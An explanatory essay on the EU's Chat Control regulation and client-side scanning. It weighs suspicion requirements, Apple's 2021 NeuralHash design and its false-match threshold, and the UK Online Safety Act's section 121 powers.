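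The new law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, according to the English edition of anoni.net's digest, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Under the official text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it applies until 3 April 2028 and does not cover audio, or messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" also exclude a check on the sender's phone just before the app encrypts the message.

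A provider does not need to suspect anyone before it scans. The regulation treats suspicion mainly as a result of the scan, since the provider must report every "reasoned and verified suspicion" of abuse to the police or a child-protection organisation. An employee must first confirm a new image or a case of grooming, but does not have to confirm a match with a known image.

The company must also use the least intrusive tools available and keep errors as low as possible. Software that scans text may look only for patterns that point to abuse and must not be able to work out what a conversation is about. That condition is hard to reconcile with detecting grooming, which depends on the whole conversation.

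### The case for scanning everyone

Supporters of voluntary scanning have a strong argument against a suspicion requirement, because many offenders are not under suspicion. If no member of the motorcycle group had made a report, there would have been no evidence to show a judge. A child abused by her father may be too young or frightened to tell anyone, and a scan that finds his pictures may be the first sign that she needs help.

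Nearly 250 child-rights organisations warned about the effects of letting the exception lapse in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU lapse in child safety rules raises concerns*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, argues that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. In a joint statement published by Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, child-rights groups call for a permanent legal basis covering every form of abuse, including grooming.

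These groups have good reason to want more than image matching, which misses grooming and new photographs. But the foundation's claim about privacy applies only to known images, so it does not support the much more intrusive scans for grooming.

The Children's Rights Alliance in Ireland also wants permanent rules. The Irish Examiner's *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules* reports that Noeline Blackwell, who works for the alliance, considers it a flaw that the temporary exception leaves out encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal. This gap is large because an offender can avoid scanning by using an encrypted app.

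The Council also has a practical objection to limiting searches to particular users. It fears that companies would then find less abuse material than they do now, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. The concern is realistic, because a provider that may check only people already under suspicion will find few new suspects. But the number of detections is a poor measure of success, since many reports lead to neither an arrest nor the identification of a child.

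According to anoni.net's summary of a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, the Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty kept some companies from scanning on a large scale throughout the EU. A permanent exception might persuade more of them to do so. According to the cable, France and Hungary insisted on including grooming, and France presented the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession that governments had already made to the Parliament.

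Spain mentioned a Spanish organisation that had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Many of the videos were probably public, since an outside organisation could find them, and companies are already allowed to search public content without a special exception. The example shows that companies miss abuse material, but it is weak evidence for scanning private messages.

Meister reported in June that Italy, Poland and Austria remained critical of any scanning by providers, while Germany favoured wide voluntary scanning even though its government had publicly opposed scanning without suspicion. In an open letter, a German campaign coalition blamed the interior ministry for Germany's position and asked the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, to make sure that Germany voted against such scanning.

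### The case for suspicion

Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate Party politician who negotiates for the Greens in the Parliament, says that any law allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) quotes her as saying that the Parliament is standing firm out of respect for the rule of law. She is more certain than the case law permits, because the EU Court has never ruled on scanning the content of messages. But the Council's own lawyers share much of her concern, and objected to Cyprus's proposed compromise because it still involved a general search of private communications.

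The German Bar Association rejects the idea that voluntary scanning raises fewer problems than mandatory scanning. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, argues that letting companies choose whether to carry out mass surveillance without suspicion does not make it compatible with the rule of law (Reuter 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). His argument is convincing from the user's point of view, because a woman who writes to her doctor through a service that scans has no more choice than if a court had ordered the scan.

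The association wants a judge to approve each search based on concrete suspicion. It would limit searches to named suspects and known images, and protect messages between lawyers and clients. This is stricter than the Parliament's 2023 position, which allowed orders for groups and for new images. Under the association's proposal, the provider could search only the messages of the man in the report, not those of the rest of the motorcycle group.

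Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reported on 1 December that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists had urged the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning. In a similar letter in September 2025, several hundred scientists had argued that no filter could check the pictures of hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy. This objection applies more strongly to classifiers than to the detection of known images, which is far more accurate.

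### The talks in autumn 2026

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission held their sixth round of political talks on 29 September. Ireland, which had taken over the Presidency in July, proposed making voluntary scanning permanent in an adapted form. It also proposed that providers draw up "search plans" before scanning private content. A plan would apparently describe the company's technology and its safeguards against errors, but even Germany's negotiators were unsure what the term meant, Rudl reported.

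The plans would cover specific parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. Scanning parts of a service falls far short of requiring individualised suspicion. A company might decide to scan every group with more than 100 members, which would include the motorcycle group and thousands of others. This would be narrower than scanning the entire service, but nobody would need a reason to suspect anyone in those groups.

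The negotiators agreed on the tasks of the EU Centre that day but not on private messages. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a campaigner's summary of a Council document, reports that the Irish Presidency acknowledged it had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for such messages. Some governments opposed orders against particular users, while others opposed any order that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. Some governments might accept later checks on voluntary scanning, but the Presidency insisted that the rules must not prevent or delay such scanning.

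According to the German cable, the two sides were still far apart in November. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Others wanted to leave out grooming, and a third group wanted to allow searches only for known images. The Parliament's negotiators wanted to limit searches to known images and particular users, and to require prior approval. Their position on new images was stricter than the Parliament's had been in 2023.

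Javier Zarzalejos, the Spanish conservative who leads the Parliament's negotiating team, had reached compromises with the Presidency, but the negotiators from other political groups would not support them. According to the cable Rudl describes, Ireland therefore considered involving the leaders of the political groups in the talks. Gregorová said she was worried about this attempt to bypass the negotiators. The Presidency denied having contacted the group leaders.

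The governments' ambassadors discussed the regulation on 2 December, but no result had become public by 6 December. The next political session is due on 8 December. If it fails, companies can still scan unencrypted messages under the temporary exception until April 2028, so the governments are under less pressure to accept a suspicion requirement.

A leak published the day before the ambassadors met suggested that the final text might contain both permanent voluntary scanning and broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital-rights group, called this ridiculous, arguing that adding targeted measures to mass surveillance does not make it a compromise. He is right that a suspicion requirement protects few people if it applies only to orders and companies can still scan everyone. In May, the Presidency had already asked governments whether it made sense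 to allow voluntary scanning alongside orders with stricter conditions.

The leaked draft also reopened the question of encryption. According to Reuter, Ireland proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The negotiators had provisionally agreed on a general clause that the law must not weaken encryption or oblige anyone to decrypt messages. The Presidency described the effect of that clause differently in May and June. It treated encrypted content as outside the regulation in its May note, but wrote in its June note that encrypted communications are included and that nothing in the law may undermine their security.

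Without an explicit exclusion like the one in the temporary regulation, a company could argue that scanning a picture on the user's phone before encrypting it does not weaken encryption. The German Bar Association fears that the change would allow companies to scan pictures this way voluntarily.

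## Checks on the user's own device

Several proposals would have the user's phone or computer check a picture before an app encrypts it, which is known as on-device or client-side scanning. Supporters argue that this protects privacy better than scanning on a company's servers, because nobody learns anything about a picture that does not match. Critics reply that it only moves the search of everybody from the company's servers to users' own devices. Both can be right, because scanning on the device may reveal less about innocent people than scanning on a server and still be a search without suspicion. Much depends on what the device does after a match, and on whether it runs the check for everyone or only for people named in a warrant.

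### Apple's 2021 design

In August 2021 Apple published the first concrete design for such a system. The design covered only photographs being uploaded to iCloud Photos, so a user could avoid the check by not storing photographs there. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains how the system was meant to work.

NCMEC and other child-safety organisations would supply hashes of known abuse images. Apple would blind the list, scrambling it so that nobody could read the hashes, and store it on every phone. Hiding the hashes was partly meant to protect the children in the pictures. The researcher Neal Krawetz has shown that a PhotoDNA hash can yield a tiny grey thumbnail, sometimes clear enough to identify a face, although NeuralHash codes are shorter and seem to reveal much less.

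Before uploading a photograph, the phone would use NeuralHash to compute the photograph's perceptual hash. It would then compare the hash with the blinded list using private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding what two lists have in common without disclosing the rest. The user would not learn whether the photograph had matched.

The phone would put the result, the hash and a simplified copy of the picture in an encrypted "safety voucher" and upload it with the photograph. The voucher would have two layers of encryption. Apple could remove one layer only if the photograph matched, and the other only if the account had enough matches. The second layer would use threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces. If the threshold is ten, any ten pieces rebuild the key, but nine reveal nothing about it. Each matching photograph would give Apple one more piece.

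Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). Once an account reached it, Apple's servers would decrypt the matching vouchers and test the simplified copies with a second perceptual hash. An employee would review any copies that matched again. If the employee confirmed the matches, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

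Every photograph and its voucher would have gone to Apple, whether or not there was a match. Apple promised that it would not be able to read the vouchers of people below the threshold. That is an advantage over Google's system, in which one match can lead an employee to open a file, but it also means that a man with 29 listed images would have escaped notice.

### What a threshold of 30 does

Suppose a woman has 100,000 lawful photographs and the software wrongly matches one lawful photograph in a million. If the errors are independent, so that one false match does not make another more likely, the chance that she has at least one is

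1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%.

On average, a library like hers has 0.1 false matches. The chance of 30 or more is approximately

e⁻⁰·¹ × 0.1³⁰ / 30!, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶³,

where 30! means 30 × 29 × 28 and so on down to 1. If a billion people had libraries like hers, about 95 million would have a false match, but almost certainly nobody would have 30.

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, explained in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* how Apple chose its threshold for flagging an account. Apple had measured about 3 false matches per 100 million photographs, but assumed one per million to be safe. It also assumed a photo library larger than any on iCloud, and chose a threshold that would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion. Working backwards from these figures gives an assumed library of nearly 6 million photographs.

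This calculation fails if false matches come in groups, as they might for the father photographing his son in the bath. Suppose the woman's library consists of 2,500 bursts of 40 almost identical shots, and the software matches either a whole burst or none of it. One falsely matched burst is then enough to pass the threshold. If the software falsely matches one burst in a million, the chance that her library passes the threshold is 1 in 400. The shots in a real burst vary more than this, so fewer of them would match together.

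Error rates may also differ between users. Open Privacy, a research organisation, pointed out that only about 500,000 of Apple's 100 million test pictures were pornographic, and that NeuralHash might not work equally well on all kinds of image. Suppose a photographer has 100,000 lawful nudes of adults, and the software wrongly matches one in 5,000 of them. He can expect 20 false matches, and even if they are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 2%.

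An attacker could cause false matches deliberately by giving 30 harmless pictures the hashes of listed ones and sending them to a victim. Programmers showed how to make such pictures soon after extracting NeuralHash. Apple intended its second hash to catch them. Rescorla thought it would help only if it stayed secret, which was easier because it ran on servers and not on phones.

### Why Apple dropped the plan

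Apple postponed the system in September 2021, after researchers had published attacks on NeuralHash, and abandoned it in December 2022. Erik Neuenschwander, who was responsible for user privacy and child safety at Apple, explained the decision in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted the company to scan. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

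Critics had made both points in 2021, and Apple had answered the second by promising to refuse any government demand to search for other material. Apple's change of mind matters because the company knew the design better than anyone, but it gave no evidence in the letter that the cryptography had failed.

### Searching the phone

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, fourteen specialists in computer security and cryptography, set out the fullest case against on-device scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021). They object that it searches everybody "without either a warrant or individualized suspicion". They call it bulk interception and argue that countries which prohibit bulk interception should prohibit on-device scanning too.

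That objection also applies to scanning on servers, but it is stronger for scanning on phones. A server can check only what people send or upload, while a phone also holds pictures and notes that its owner never meant to share. Abelson and colleagues argue that only a policy decision prevents a scanner of outgoing photographs from searching everything else on the phone.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said it was a misunderstanding that the system would check more than iCloud photographs. Rescorla replied on Educated Guesswork that Apple could extend it fairly easily. The employees who checked matches would use the simplified copies in the vouchers, so Apple would not need the original photographs on its servers. Rescorla is right that the technology would allow this, though Federighi was describing Apple's intentions.

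In 2009 China required new computers to include Green Dam, software that the government presented as a pornography filter. According to Abelson and colleagues, it also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. A bug let any website a user visited take control of the computer. Apple's design was far more careful, but a scanner on every phone is still a tempting target for criminals and foreign governments.

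An offender can avoid a scanner built into one messaging app by switching to another. A scanner built into the operating system can monitor every app, but a flaw in it could expose the whole phone. Apple chose an option between these two, attaching the check to the process that uploads photographs.

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, even though they may search the person's pockets without one. San Diego police had stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags and arrested him after finding guns in his car. They then searched his smartphone without a warrant and found evidence linking him to a gang shooting. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that searching a phone would typically reveal "far more than the most exhaustive search of a house".

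*Riley* strengthens the argument that a phone deserves the same protection as a home. If *Kyllo* protects every detail inside a home because it is a home, a court could apply the same rule to a phone. Together with the property argument from *Jardines*, this would make a compulsory scan harder to defend on a phone than on a company's server. But *Riley* does not settle whether a scan is a search, because the officers in that case could look at anything on the phone, while a scan for contraband reveals only whether any is present.

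### Letting outsiders check the list

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022), by two British government experts, answered the technical objections. Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson held a similar post in cryptanalysis at GCHQ. They wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, but stressed that they were not stating government policy.

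Levy and Robinson argued that a false match would have to pass several independent checks before anyone reported the user to the police. They accepted that offenders who trade images would evade detection by using altered apps that do not report accurately. But they thought the method would work better against grooming, because a child who is being groomed has no reason to disable a check on her own phone.

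One proposal would have the world's child-protection organisations supply a single, consistent list, to address the fear that the list could be changed. They would give public cryptographic assurances that it contained only abuse images, and auditors would examine it in private. This would make secret additions harder, but it would not answer the objection about individualised suspicion, because phones would still check everyone's pictures even if the list were perfect.

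Apple had proposed something similar. It would include a hash only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it, and would publish a short code, called a root hash, computed from the whole blinded list. A user could compare the published code with the one on her phone. If Apple had given her a different list, the codes would not match.

Rescorla found the reasoning sound but thought it provided only limited assurance. Two friendly governments could agree to put each other's political targets on both lists. Apple could also give everybody one worldwide list and sort the matches by country on its servers. And a user has to rely on the phone to report its own code accurately, which a compromised phone might not do.

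An auditor who sees every original picture can still miss an addition to the list that targets other material. Abelson and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter an abuse image until it has the same perceptual hash as, say, a photograph of the Tiananmen protests, and then get the altered image onto the list. The auditor would see only abuse images, but phones would also flag the protest photograph. An honest reviewer would reject the match, but government pressure might lead a reviewer to accept it.

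In 2023 Sarah Scheffler and two colleagues at Princeton University published cryptographic methods that address part of this problem. Outside groups could certify that they had approved a list without revealing it to the public. A company could also prove that a particular lawful picture would not match, which would expose the trick with the protest photograph if somebody thought to ask about it. A third method would eventually tell users about false matches. The researchers acknowledged that cryptography could not resolve every concern about trust.

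These methods would be valuable for scans on servers too, because they would give a court better evidence that a scan looks only for contraband.

### Reporting matches to the authorities

A report under Apple's design would have given police much stronger grounds than many CyberTips do. An officer could have told a judge that 30 pictures had matched, that a second method had confirmed the matches, and that an employee had looked at copies of them. That would easily have been probable cause to search the account.

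Strong evidence in a report does not justify the search that produced it. If Congress required scans on users' own devices, they would face the same obstacle under *Edmond* as compulsory scans on servers.

Apple's employees would have seen only simplified copies of the photographs. Under the reasoning in *Lowers*, an officer could probably look at those copies without a warrant but would need one to open the full photographs, which might show faces or a room more clearly.

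The design does better under the European test of proportionality because it reveals little about people below the threshold. The reasoning of the German number-plate ruling of 2018 implies that the check would still interfere with every owner's rights. A scanner leaves encryption intact, so *Podchasov* does not directly forbid it. But if the scanner gives attackers a new way into every phone, the court's objection to weakening everyone's protection applies almost as strongly.

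A government would also have to show that the scan finds enough offenders despite altered apps. Lowering the threshold to one match would catch more people but bring back the 10% chance of a false match for the woman with 100,000 photographs.

### Warning only the user

A phone can also check a picture and show the result only to its user. In 2021 Apple announced such a feature for children's accounts in Messages. A classifier on the phone would blur any sexually explicit picture the child received, warn the child and offer help. It would also warn the child before she sent one. Apple would not gain access to the messages.

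The original plan also allowed the phone to notify parents if a child viewed or sent the picture. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* objected that this would probably affect LGBTQ+ teenagers disproportionately and might reveal a child's sexuality to abusive parents. Abelson and colleagues add that most threats to children come from people they know, including family members. When Apple released the warnings in December 2021, it left out the notifications to parents.

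A warning that only the user sees largely avoids the problem of suspicion. The police learn nothing, so a judge has no flag to assess and there is little need for the protection of probable cause. Mistakes also do much less harm. If the software blurs a picture of a rash that a boy is sending to his doctor, he can dismiss the warning and send it, whereas a mistaken report might bring the police to his home. The feature is still an intrusion, and an adult should be able to turn it off, but it is much easier to justify as proportionate than a report to the police.

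Levy and Robinson proposed a similar check for grooming. A language model on the phone would look for signs of it in a conversation, warn the child and encourage her to report the conversation to a human moderator. They noted that researchers still needed to study how a mistaken warning might affect the child's relationship with the other person.

Levy and Robinson say offenders often send children abuse images to persuade them to send images of themselves. Apple's reporting system would not have detected one such image sent in a message, because it covered only iCloud Photos and required 30 matches. A warning on the child's phone might prompt the child to report the sender, which would give the police a reason to suspect him in particular. But many frightened children will not report anyone, and a warning does nothing about offenders who willingly exchange images with each other.

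The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) supports a stricter check that blocks an abuse image before the user can send it through an encrypted service. If the phone does not also report the sender, blocking protects the child from further circulation of the image without exposing the sender to a mistaken investigation. But an offender could try one picture after another to learn which are on the list, then alter those that the phone blocks, a weakness that Apple's design avoided. If the phone blocks a lawful picture by mistake, the user also cannot choose to send it anyway, as she could after a warning.

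The safeguards against secret changes still matter when a phone only warns or blocks. Abelson and colleagues say their security analysis applies regardless of whom the system notifies, since software that can recognise a picture needs only an update to start reporting it. That risk is real and justifies controls on updates, but it is hardly a reason to treat a warning like a police report.

*Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026) criticises client-side scanning, parental controls and social-media bans for treating children as risks to manage or users to monitor, rather than as legitimate users. This criticism applies well to automatic messages to parents but is less convincing against a warning that leaves the decision to the child.

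### Scanning only the phones named in a warrant

A judge could also authorise a scan of one suspect's phone. Abelson and colleagues consider this more consistent with privacy and human-rights law than scanning every device. They apply principles that a Carnegie Endowment study group drew up for police access to phones. Under those principles, the police need legal authorisation and must not be able to use a tool for accessing one phone for mass surveillance.

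Those principles bar a company from installing a dormant scanner on every phone and switching it on when a warrant arrives. The dormant software would still give attackers a new target, and a government could switch it on everywhere. The police would have to install the scanner only on the phone named in the warrant. Doing that secretly usually means exploiting a security flaw or making the company send a special update. If people come to fear such updates, they may also stop installing updates that fix security flaws.

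A warrant based on probable cause and limited to one suspect's phone, listed material and a set period would satisfy the American standard and the main requirements of *Zakharov*. A scan under such a warrant could be less intrusive than an ordinary phone search, because police who seize a phone under the kind of warrant *Riley* requires often copy all its data, while a limited scanner would report only pictures on the list.

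However, police may have little use for such a scan once they have enough evidence to seize the phone, which may also be a problem with the EU's proposed orders against particular users. A limited scan makes most sense when police want to watch a suspect for a few weeks without alerting him, or when a court orders monitoring of a convicted offender after his release, but neither use finds offenders whom nobody suspects.

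### Section 121 in the United Kingdom

British law already contains a power that could require checks on users' devices. Under section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the communications regulator, Ofcom, may order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material in private as well as public messages. Ofcom may do this only if it considers the order necessary and proportionate. It does not have to suspect any particular user, and no judge has to approve the order in advance.

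Ofcom may also order a company to use its best endeavours to develop or obtain suitable technology. Ofcom must first send a warning notice and obtain a report from an independent expert. It will always assess whether compliance is technically feasible, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* (2026).

The power is not yet ready for use. In May 2026 Ofcom published its final guidance and its advice on minimum standards of accuracy. According to Ofcom's (2023) implementation plan, last updated on 28 July 2026, the responsible minister must still approve the standards, and technologies that meet them must then be accredited.

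The act does not mention client-side scanning, but an encrypted service could hardly comply without it. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) summarises a response from the social network X, which argued that software cannot identify particular content without compromising end-to-end encryption. Ofcom declined to rule out any type of technology at the accreditation stage. It said it would consider users' rights, including whether a less intrusive measure could achieve a similar result, when deciding whether to issue a notice to a particular company. It conceded that suitable technology "may not currently exist".

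The National Crime Agency wanted accuracy tests to state the ratio of innocent to illegal material. Under the accuracy standards, Ofcom will require developers to report false-positive rates, but it will not fix a ratio or make them all use the same test data. A product could therefore be accredited on figures that give little indication of how many of its flags would be right on a messaging app, which matters when illegal pictures are rare. Ofcom can order further tests before it issues a notice, and it would need them to judge proportionality soundly.

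Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that such notices would in effect end encrypted messaging in the UK and violate the rights to privacy and free expression under the European Convention. *Podchasov* supports the privacy argument, since the Convention also binds Britain. But that case concerned a duty to decrypt, and Ofcom could try to argue that it doesn't apply to a phone that only blocks listed images without reporting them to anyone.

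A separate British duty makes that distinction harder to maintain. Since 7 April 2026, messaging and social-media services have had to report to the National Crime Agency any child abuse content they detect. If the company learns of each match, it will probably have to report the sender, which would turn the blocking tool into a reporting tool. If only the phone registers the match, the company can argue that it has detected nothing.
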